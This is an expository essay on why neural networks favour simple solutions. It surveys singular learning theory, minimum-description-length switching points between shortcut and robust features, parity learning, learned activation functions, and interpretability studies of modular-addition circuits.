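The more common view is that gradient descent itself has a useful bias. If one straight border can separate two categories, many others can too. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent moves towards the border that leaves the widest gap between the categories, even though the training objective doesn't specify this. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites cases in which such biases don't improve predictions, along with growing evidence that stochastic gradient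 descent behaves much like random sampling from the solutions that fit the training data.

Direct tests have produced conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check with up to 32 training examples and found that it predicted worse than SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular physics on much larger training sets and found that typical solutions often predicted at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they studied training sets of intermediate size.

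Guessing weight settings at random was impractical, since even labelling 30 images at random from ten categories gets them all right only once in 10^30 attempts. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a technique from physics, on networks of at least 75,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours moves to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. The size of the correction needed to visit all combinations equally often gives an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

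The table gives test accuracy for their basic network. "Typical solution" means the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data perfectly. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Images | Training examples | Typical solution (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
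| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. The typical solution does get much better with more data, and 75 per cent accuracy is remarkable for a network drawn, in effect, at random from all those that fit 600 images. But the gap between the typical solution and gradient descent shrinks partly because it is measured in percentage points. On the digits, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio fell only on the clothing images, from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was clearly better in every case.

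The effect of a network's size is also unclear. Pakman and colleagues found that typical solutions predicted better in wider networks, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width helped SGD but not guess and check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified kind of network that guess and check improves with depth but not with width. They consider the question still open for wide, deep networks in general. Networks with weights of ±1, fitted to a few hundred examples, also differ greatly from those in commercial use.

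I think the network's design accounts for much of the simplicity bias and training adds to it. Mingard and colleagues allow for this. They aim to explain why large networks predict well at all, not why some do better than others. They think the way SGD learns useful features probably helps explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that training adds.

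### When "simple" only means "common"

Even if the volume hypothesis were true, it might not explain much. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Saying that a network predicts well because most solutions predict well doesn't explain why most of them do. Whether a solution predicts well also depends on the new data it is tested on, so it can't be a property of the training set and the network alone. They prefer to start from the simplicity bias and treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of it.

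This only helps if "simple" means something other than "takes up a lot of the space of weights". *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) comes close to defining it that way, since it counts a hypothesis as simpler, relative to a given network, if it takes up more of that space. By that definition, random weights favour simple functions in every possible network, including the chaotic one that predicted badly, so the claim can't help us predict whether a network will learn well.

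Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring complexity separately. But part of their result would still hold for almost any network. Suppose at least 1/1,024 of the weight settings produce a particular function. At most 1,024 functions can have a share that large, so anyone who knows the network's design can list them and identify this one with 10 bits. Any function with a large share therefore has a short description, apart from the fixed number of bits needed to describe the network.

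Some simple functions are unlikely to arise from random weights. A few lines of code can check whether a string of bits reads the same in both directions, but a plain network can't reuse one comparison for every pair of positions. It needs separate weights for each pair, so random weights will rarely produce this function. A strong preference for simple functions also isn't enough to make a network useful. A network that could compute only "always yes" and "always no" would have that preference but would be useless.

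Experiments had to test whether the bias is strong enough to offset the growing number of complex functions, and whether the functions it favours resemble those found in real data. The chaotic network shows that the bias can be too weak to offset that number. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks with specialised units that even favour complex functions. It also cites a finding that transformers can have such an extreme simplicity bias that they fail to learn some targets from noisy data.

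### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, makes the idea of volume more precise. It applies to models in which many different weight settings do the same thing. For example, if you double all the weights coming into a ReLU unit and halve those going out, the network's output stays the same. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, the mathematician Murfet says that this symmetry alone would be a rather boring technicality. He finds the theory interesting because different regions of weight space can have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

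The theory measures this redundancy by the volume of weight settings around a solution that have nearly the same *loss*, the network's average penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. For example, in a model with two weights, each between −1 and 1, we can ask what share of the settings have a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum.

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights have to be close to zero, and only about one setting in 13,000 qualifies.
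- If the loss is w₁², the other weight doesn't matter, and one setting in 100 qualifies.
- If the loss is w₁⁴, the valley has a much flatter floor, and one setting in 10 qualifies.

As the tolerance ε shrinks, the share of settings within it falls roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the *learning coefficient*, is 1, 1/2 and 1/4 in these three cases. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ is d/2. Redundancy lowers it, often by a lot. In this theory, the slogan that learning favours simple solutions means that it favours solutions with a smaller λ, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this is not the same as having fewer parameters.

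The consequences for learning follow in a few steps. A Bayesian learner multiplies the probability of each weight setting by e^(−n × loss) after n examples. Within a region around one solution, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum then lose most of their probability. Those that keep it fill a share of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the natural logarithm gives its *free energy*:

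free energy ≈ n × loss + λ ln n.

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. As in MDL, one term penalises poor fit and the other penalises complexity, but here the complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the formula to show that the learner can favour a simpler, less accurate solution while data are scarce. It does so as long as n / ln n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.

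Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10 and a complex one has a λ of 60, but the simple one's loss is higher by 0.01. Their free energies, leaving out the loss they share, are as follows.

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 553 |
| 54,500 | 654 | 654 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 691 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner overwhelmingly favours the simple solution even though that solution is less accurate, but with 100,000 it favours the complex one just as strongly. If the accurate solution is complex, a preference for low λ means the learner needs more examples before it favours that solution, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

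This result is exact only for Bayesian learning with a great deal of data, but there is some evidence that networks trained with SGD behave similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to continue examples of a linear relationship. The transformers first moved towards a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then settled on a memorizing solution with a higher one. More training had roughly the effect that more data would have on a Bayesian learner. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that SGD follows the formula.

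*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum essay, objects that the theory doesn't explain why networks predict new data well. The objection is strong if the theory is meant to explain Occam's razor. The value of λ depends on how the weights encode functions, and the free energy formula would still hold for a model designed to give complicated functions a low λ. To conclude that real networks favour functions that are simple in some ordinary sense, we need to know more about how they turn weights into functions.

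### Whether a low λ means a short description

No general link has been established between a solution having a low λ and having a short description. Classical MDL theory assumes that each parameter setting gives a different hypothesis, and neural networks violate that assumption. Several recent works try to establish such a link.

Urdshals and colleagues extended minimum description length (MDL) to networks with redundant weights. Their two-part code uses fewer bits for hypotheses that take up more of the weight space. Its message is about λ log n bits longer than one from a code based on the true source, where n is the number of examples and λ is smaller when there is more redundancy. For a model with a million parameters and a billion examples, the excess would be about 15 million bits with no redundancy (λ = 500,000) and about 300,000 bits if λ were 10,000.

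They also tested the idea on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then recorded how many distinct levels each model still needed. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). So λ seems to track how much detail a network's weights contain. The researchers warn that their estimates are sensitive to technical settings and probably differ from the true values.

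The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true source exactly. More importantly, its code gives short descriptions to whatever the network makes common, so the theorem links λ only to description length in that code. A function could have a short description in that code and a long one in an ordinary programming language, or the reverse.

A forum comment, *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, suggests a way to connect the network's language with general programs, which it credits to Lucius Bushnaq. If the weights are a string of 1,000 bits, and a computer runs whatever program the string begins with and ignores the rest, then a 10-bit program leaves 990 bits free. So 2^990 strings run that program, or one in 1,024. Choosing strings uniformly at random therefore gives each program Solomonoff's weight of 2^(−length), with the unused bits corresponding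 to redundant weights. *From SLT to AIT* uses this connection to derive a limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks, which also covers new data that differ from the training data. Whether real networks come close to this picture depends on how compactly they can represent a general program, and a design with no way to repeat a step will need many copies of the same weights.

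Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, give a reason to expect that λ and program length will sometimes rank programs differently. They study programs for a simulated computer that may misread parts of its own instructions, and calculate how each kind of error affects the output. One program reports whether a short string contains the letter A. Its code can vary in 30 directions, but small changes noticeably affect the results in only four of them. Two programs that compute the same function can differ in how sensitive they are to such changes, and a Bayesian learner may then prefer one to the other. Programs that correct their own errors have an advantage, because small mistakes in their code do little harm, which limits how high their λ can be. Error correction usually takes extra instructions, so the program with the lower λ may well be the longer one.

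## What happens when the target is complex

Grünwald argues that preferring simplicity is a strategy for limited data. If so, the preference should mislead a learner about a complex target at first and matter less as examples accumulate. Researchers have tested this by giving networks several ways to predict the same labels, some simpler than others, and checking which ones the networks use.

### The switching point

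Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it followed MDL, and work out when it should move from a simple hypothesis to a complex one. As with the line and the ninth-degree curve, the expected total for N examples is L + N × b bits, where L is the length of the hypothesis and b is the average number of bits it needs to encode each label. The complex hypothesis has a higher L but, if it predicts better, a lower b. It gives the shorter total once

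N > (L of the complex one − L of the simple one) / (b of the simple one − b of the complex one).

The switch comes when the number of examples exceeds the difference in length divided by the bits saved per example. If a complex hypothesis is 50,000 bits longer and saves 0.05 bits per example, the switch comes at 1 million examples. If it saves only 0.005 bits per example, the switch comes at 10 million.

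Enough data will therefore always outweigh the preference for simplicity if the complex hypothesis predicts the training data better than the simple one. If the two predict equally well, the learner keeps the simple one however much data it sees.

### Measuring length by speed of learning

To apply the formula to a network, we need to know L. Measuring L by writing out the weights is useless, because the answer is the same whatever the network has learned. The small network that Marty and colleagues trained has about 850,000 weights, which would take 27 million bits at the usual precision.

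They used *prequential coding* instead. In this method, a sender and a receiver have the same pictures, untrained network and training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels, which takes about 1 bit per label for yes-or-no labels because the untrained network's predictions are no better than chance. Both then train the network on that batch. The next batch takes fewer bits per label because the network now gives the correct labels a higher probability. They retrain after every batch. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can also train the finished network, although the sender never transmits any weights.

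Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 900 take 0.6 bits each and the next 9,000 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 2,440 bits. If the finished network could encode the same 10,000 labels at 0.1 bits each, or 1,000 bits, the remaining 1,440 bits count as the network's length. On this measure, a hypothesis is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) introduced this use of the method and compressed the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their original size. Treating the leftover bits as the network's description length was a rule of thumb, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls useful but not rigorous. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave it a firmer basis by proving that if a network fits its training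 labels almost perfectly, the leftover bits are, on average, an upper limit on the description length of its trained weights, in a code based on the training algorithm.

### A colour, a digit and a watermark

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not in other settings. For example, a network trained to tell water birds from land birds may learn to identify water birds by the water in the background, and so misclassify a duck on a lawn.

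Marty and colleagues built a task in which they could control such features. The network must classify a handwritten digit as below 5 or as 5 or more. Each picture comes from one of two environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colours are swapped. A network can identify the environment from a watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the edge of the picture, but only if it has memorized which patterns belong to which environment.

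In the first scenario there is no watermark, and three-quarters of the pictures come from one environment. Colour alone gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while the shape of the digit always does. A hypothesis based on colour needs 0.81 bits to encode each label. One that reads the shape perfectly needs none, so each extra bit in its own length takes about 1.2 more examples to justify. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. Shape works in any environment, so here more data made the networks more robust.

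In the second scenario the environments are equally common, so colour alone predicts nothing. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels and coloured the digits to match the resulting labels, so shape is right at most 85 per cent of the time. A network can predict the label from the colour without error if it can identify the environment, but that requires memorizing 100 watermarks. Doing so saves up to 0.61 bits per label. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark when they had more. Using the watermark improves predictions in the two familiar environments but may fail in a new one with unfamiliar watermarks. In this scenario more data therefore made the networks more fragile, and the preference for simplicity protected them at intermediate amounts of data.

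To predict the switching points, the researchers trained networks on pictures in which only one feature was informative, and calculated L and b for each feature. They then trained new networks on the full task with different amounts of data. They counted a switch when shuffling one feature among the test pictures began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier, and adding watermarks for the networks to memorize delayed the switch away from shape.

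This is impressive, but the lengths came from how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature on its own. So the experiment shows that these separate learning curves predict which feature will win when features compete, but not that the winning features are short in any language chosen independently of the network. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues tested only small networks on small pictures.

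A single task could contain both switches. Suppose a shortcut takes 2,000 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits to encode each label. A robust hypothesis takes 20,000 bits and 0.1 bits per label, and a fragile but perfectly accurate one takes 120,000 bits and none per label. The shortest total is in bold.

| Examples | Shortcut | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **7,000** | 21,000 | 120,000 |
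| 100,000 | 52,000 | **30,000** | 120,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,002,000 | 220,000 | **120,000** |

The learner uses the robust hypothesis only between 45,000 and 1 million examples. Its preference for simplicity is the same throughout, so we can't predict which feature a network will learn from that preference without also knowing how much data it has. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied data has already learned some of the structure that a complex hypothesis needs, which lowers L, so the switch happens with fewer examples.

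Longer training can have an effect similar to the second switch. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models trained for long enough on a fixed variety of tasks move from a general solution to one that depends on the particular tasks they saw, much as Carroll and colleagues' small transformers did.

### Competing with a good shortcut

The argument that simplicity bias can do harm goes back to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's datasets, each example consists of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number predicts the label with 95 per cent accuracy. Any one of the other 49 numbers predicts it perfectly, but this takes six cut-offs because the two labels alternate in seven bands along the number's range.

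The trained networks used only the first number, ignored the 49 perfect ones, and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. They fitted between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples, so they must have memorized many of the cases that the simple rule got wrong. When the researchers removed the first number, the same kinds of network reached 100 per cent with the same amount of data.

The switching formula may explain this. On its own, a banded feature saves one bit per example compared with guessing. Alongside the simple feature, it saves only about 0.1 bits, because the simple feature already determines the label in 90 per cent of cases. The banded feature therefore needs roughly ten times as much data to make up for its length. Data that is ample for learning a complex feature alone may be far too little when a good shortcut is available.

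Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck. The digit always matched the vehicle, so either was enough to identify the label. Four well-known image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy. The photograph adds no information about the label once the digit is known, so the formula implies that no amount of similar data would make the networks switch to it. Only different data would help, such as pictures in which the digit and the vehicle disagree. Sterkenburg expected that a high training error would probably reveal when a learner had wrongly assumed simplicity, but a shortcut that works on every training example produces no such error.

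In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that gradient descent can learn a shortcut before the true rule. The true rule is whether two particular inputs differ, and the shortcut is a third input that agrees with the label except in a small share of cases. Once the network gets most examples right, the remaining errors have little influence on the weights, so the network learns the true rule much more slowly. If the exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up wrong on nearly all the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

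This too fits the formula. The true rule saves 0.47 bits per example when exceptions make up 10 per cent of the data, but only 0.011 bits when they make up one in a thousand, so the switch then takes about 41 times as much data. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule. But the shortcut remains in a separate part of the network, whereas an ideal MDL learner would have dropped it.

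### Parity, and what counts as complex

A *parity function* computes whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd. A very short program can compute it, but changing any one of the relevant bits changes the answer, and neural networks have trouble learning it.

*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, on a task where the learner has to discover which half of the positions in a string count. For strings of 22 bits there are 705,432 possibilities, so specifying the right one takes fewer than 20 bits. Thirty error-free examples would almost always be enough to identify it, but the MLP needed about 80,000. The length of a target in an ordinary programming language can be a very poor guide to how soon a network will learn it. This supports the sceptics' point that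 simplicity depends on the language, which here is largely determined by the network's design.

More data didn't always help the transformer. On 18-bit strings, with 10,000 training steps, it classified 76 per cent of new strings correctly after training on 8,000 examples, but with 80,000 examples it did no better than chance, even on the training data. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it got a perfect score with 80,000 examples. The switching formula assumes that the learner finds the hypothesis with the shortest total, and a network with too little training may not find it.

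The two designs also failed in different ways. When some of the training labels were wrong, the MLP often memorized the errors, while the transformer was better at finding the underlying parity function. But the transformer's accuracy fell more steeply as the strings got longer, and extra data helped the MLP more with long strings. The transformer's stronger simplicity bias could plausibly explain both differences, but it also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the design alone may not explain them.

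Errors in the inputs can also lead a learner to a rule that is too simple. Suppose the true rule is "yes if all three bits are 1", each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each has a 25 per cent chance of flipping before the learner sees it. When the learner sees three 1s, the chance that the original bits were all 1s is 0.75³, or 42 per cent, so "no" is still the best prediction. Always answering "no" is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, while applying the true rule to the corrupted bits is wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. A learner with unlimited data of this kind would settle on always answering "no", and would be wrong about clean inputs in which all three bits are 1.

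In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on corrupted inputs and tested them on clean ones. The transformers did well on some functions, such as the majority vote of five particular bits, for which the true rule is also the best predictor on corrupted data. They usually failed on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, although their accuracy on corrupted data was close to the best possible. Any learner that minimized its errors on corrupted data would tend to fail in the same way, so these failures alone don't show that simplicity bias is at fault.

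A more controlled experiment does suggest that the simplicity bias can keep transformers from learning a complex function. The researchers chose a case in which the true function and a much simpler one were almost equally accurate on corrupted inputs, and the transformers learned the simpler one. They learned the true one when the training objective also rewarded functions whose output changes easily, but only if the reward was close to a particular strength. LSTMs, an older kind of network with less simplicity bias, also failed to learn the true function, because they memorized the training data.

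### Fitting the bias to the task

If networks can be too biased towards simplicity for some tasks, changing their design should help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the *activation function*, the fixed function that each unit applies to its total. ReLU, the usual choice, causes much of the simplicity bias in common designs. They searched for a replacement automatically, by repeatedly training new networks with a candidate function, testing them on examples held back from training, and adjusting the function to improve the result.

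| Task | Effect of the learned activation function |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (4 datasets) | Very little gain |
| Predicting the category of the same images as a number | Clearly higher accuracy |
| Classifying rows of tables (16 datasets) | Closes the gap with decision trees, which usually beat ordinary networks here |
| Images that combine a digit and a photograph | Shifts reliance towards either part, depending on the function |
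| Addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock | About ten times faster learning |

For image classification, a search for an activation function that began with ReLU ended with one much like a function that designers already use. Teney and colleagues think this is because researchers developed standard networks largely on such tasks. Gains on other tasks came with more complex learned functions. Teney and colleagues also searched for a single activation function for 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks. The function they found averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU, on a score that compares speed or accuracy with the best result for each task.

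However, "complex" here means that a network's output rises and falls a lot between examples. Clock addition is complex in that sense but has a very short program. The activation functions the search found for it look like sine waves, which make repeating patterns easy to represent. The search may therefore have changed the network's language so that the target became simple, rather than weakening its preference for simplicity. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that complexity is only one aspect of a network's bias. On one image dataset, networks of equal measured complexity had different accuracies.

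The best strength of simplicity bias can vary even within image classification. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. They measured simplicity by how much more a model responded to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail. In one version, strengthening the bias raised average accuracy from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent across a standard test set and two newer ones with somewhat different images. But under an attack that makes tiny pixel changes to cause mistakes, the same adjustment lowered accuracy from 41 to 27 per cent. On wildlife photographs, a milder increase worked best for that version, while another version did best with a bias weaker than its original one.

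Shah and colleagues suggested that simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable to both unfamiliar data and such attacks. The CLIP results mostly support the suggestion about attacks but not the one about unfamiliar data. This may be because the newer test sets were not designed to make shortcuts fail, so the simple features were still reliable.

There is also evidence that standard networks would often benefit from a stronger bias toward simplicity. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's output bends along straight paths between pairs of examples. Among image classifiers trained with 27 different settings, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Penalizing this bending improved results in image and text classification, in further training of CLIP, and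 in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. These results are compatible with those of Teney and colleagues, because the same standard design can have too weak a simplicity bias for one task and too strong a bias for another.

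## The view that trained networks contain compact algorithms

People who expect simple internals think that a network that learns a simple function usually computes it with a short procedure, though it could use a roundabout one, like the leap-year program with 400 stored answers. Furman (2026) argues for this view in detail in *Deep learning as program synthesis*. He proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Training would then do roughly what Solomonoff's predictor does, but without trying every program. He says the idea isn't original to him and that many researchers at leading AI companies already believe it.

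Furman uses "program" to mean a computation made of small steps, each of which looks at only a few inputs. For example, a table showing whether each string of 40 bits contains an odd number of 1s needs 2^40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A chain of 39 steps, each combining two bits using a four-entry table, gives the same answers with 156 entries in total.

The hypothesis requires that the learner be biased towards simplicity and that real tasks tend to have simple solutions. There is decent evidence for both conditions, but it mostly concerns the functions that networks learn. Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether the mechanism that computes the function is also simple.

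### Adding on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this first memorized their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. This delayed generalization is known as *grokking*.

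In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of such a network to see what had changed. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, making 40,000 passes through the training set. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

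By then, the network's weights placed each number on several circles. On one of them, each step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees, so 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 70 at 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees. Since a full turn returns to the same point, this is the same position as 38.2 degrees, where 17 lies.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

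cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

For 60 and 70 this gives (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884), or 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, which is 1 if the two match and lower otherwise.

One circle can't separate all the answers reliably. On this circle, 25 lies only about 3 degrees from 17, so their scores are almost equal. The network used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. The table shows the result for 60 + 70 if every circle counts equally.

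| Possible answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the correct answer wins easily.

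### Taking parts out

A neat description of some weights could be just a pattern that the researchers happened to like, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs with *ablations*, removing or replacing part of the network and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

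They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer with short trigonometric formulas, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. When they deleted the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the hidden layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among 113 answers would give. It is hard to see how all these results could hold if the network were doing something else.

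In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network with ReLU units on addition modulo 23, then swapped in other activation functions without retraining. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than chance. Their account of the mechanism explains this, since contributions that change sign with a unit's input cancel across the network, and x and x³ produce only such contributions.

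### How much shorter the algorithm is

An answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits and a table of all the answers about 87,000. Storing a + b and b + a together would roughly halve the larger table. The circle algorithm needs a general formula, plus 22 bits to specify five frequencies out of 56. If the formula takes 2,000 bits to write as a program, the algorithm is about 13 times shorter than the table of training answers, and it also gives the answers for the other 70 per cent of pairs. Under MDL, it would be a better description than a table once there were about 300 training pairs.

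But training didn't directly reward the network for being short. Nanda and colleagues used *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions that work with small weights. Without this or some other form of regularization, their networks never generalized. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports that memorizing takes larger weights as the training set grows, while the general algorithm needs the same weights however much data there is. In this task, then, the size of the weights behaves a little like description length. The match isn't perfect, because the same experiments found extreme cases in which memorizing needed smaller weights than the general algorithm.

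Nanda et al. divide training into three phases. The network memorizes for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually builds the *circuit* for the general algorithm. A circuit is a part of a network's internals that researchers have identified as carrying out a particular step. From about 9,400 passes, weight decay removes what the network memorized, and only then does accuracy on new pairs jump. He et al., however, report that in their network the circles already grow during memorization, mixed with many unwanted frequencies that weight decay later prunes. On that account, the network never had a separate lookup table for the algorithm to replace. Both descriptions could be right, because the two networks differ in design and in the share of data used for training.

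The description of what the network's weights do is compact, but the network itself is not small. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give imply roughly 227,000 weights, about 18 for every possible question.

### Whether networks agree on one algorithm

If training searches for simple programs, different networks should often learn the same one. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported an apparent counterexample. They varied the *attention* in small transformers, which controls how much information each position takes from the others, and found two seemingly different methods for modular addition. They called the one that adds angles the "clock" and the other the "pizza".

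The pizza method takes the point halfway between two positions on the circle. For 60 and 70 on circle 14, this midpoint lies in the direction of 199.1 degrees, and doubling that gives 398.2, the same total as before. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two positions get farther apart. When they are nearly opposite, its direction is hard to read, and the network has to rely on its other circles.

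Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and concluded that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. They found the pizza's disc-shaped arrangement even in the first layer of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. They argue that the clock as first described is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, start with a doughnut-shaped arrangement, and the pizza's disc is a flattened version of this doughnut.

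This strengthens the case for a common algorithm. It is also a reason for caution, because researchers were still revising a middle step of their best-understood example almost three years after Nanda and colleagues described it as fully reverse engineered. The account of the final step has held up better, since the outputs still form a rough circle.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description that also covers networks with up to four layers. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each circle gives an approximate remainder. Circle 14 favours 17 and the numbers that differ from it by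 small multiples of 8, such as 25 and 33. The other circles favour other groups, and only 17 belongs to every group.

The number of circles needed for a clear result has been proved to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks fit this closely. A modulus ten times as large would make the full lookup table about 150 times as long but add only two or three circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circular arrangement appears consistently across studies. A well-known theory of how classifiers arrange their categories predicts an arrangement with 112 dimensions for a modulus of 113, whereas a circle needs two.

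Some networks are much less economical. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs use every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a second layer, or having the network learn a representation of the inputs, cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. A network trained by He and colleagues had 512 hidden units for a modulus of 23, although there are only 529 possible input pairs. Each unit settles on one frequency, which depends on its random starting weights. Its contribution to the answer is noisy, but the errors mostly cancel across units. Even in the idealized version, the network's output for 3 + 9 also has smaller peaks at 6 and 18, the doubles of the two inputs, which stand out half as much as the right answer. The networks seem to share a method,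 but they implement it with a lot of duplication.

### Parts that networks reuse

Modular addition is a toy problem, so Furman also discusses InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Olah and colleagues studied it in 2020 by finding images that strongly activate each unit and then tracing the weights between layers. Units in the early layers respond to edges and patches of texture. Later units respond to curves and corners, and still later ones to eyes, wheels and windows. A unit that responds to dog heads has strong connections from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The car unit combines wheels, windows and car bodies, with the windows above the wheels.

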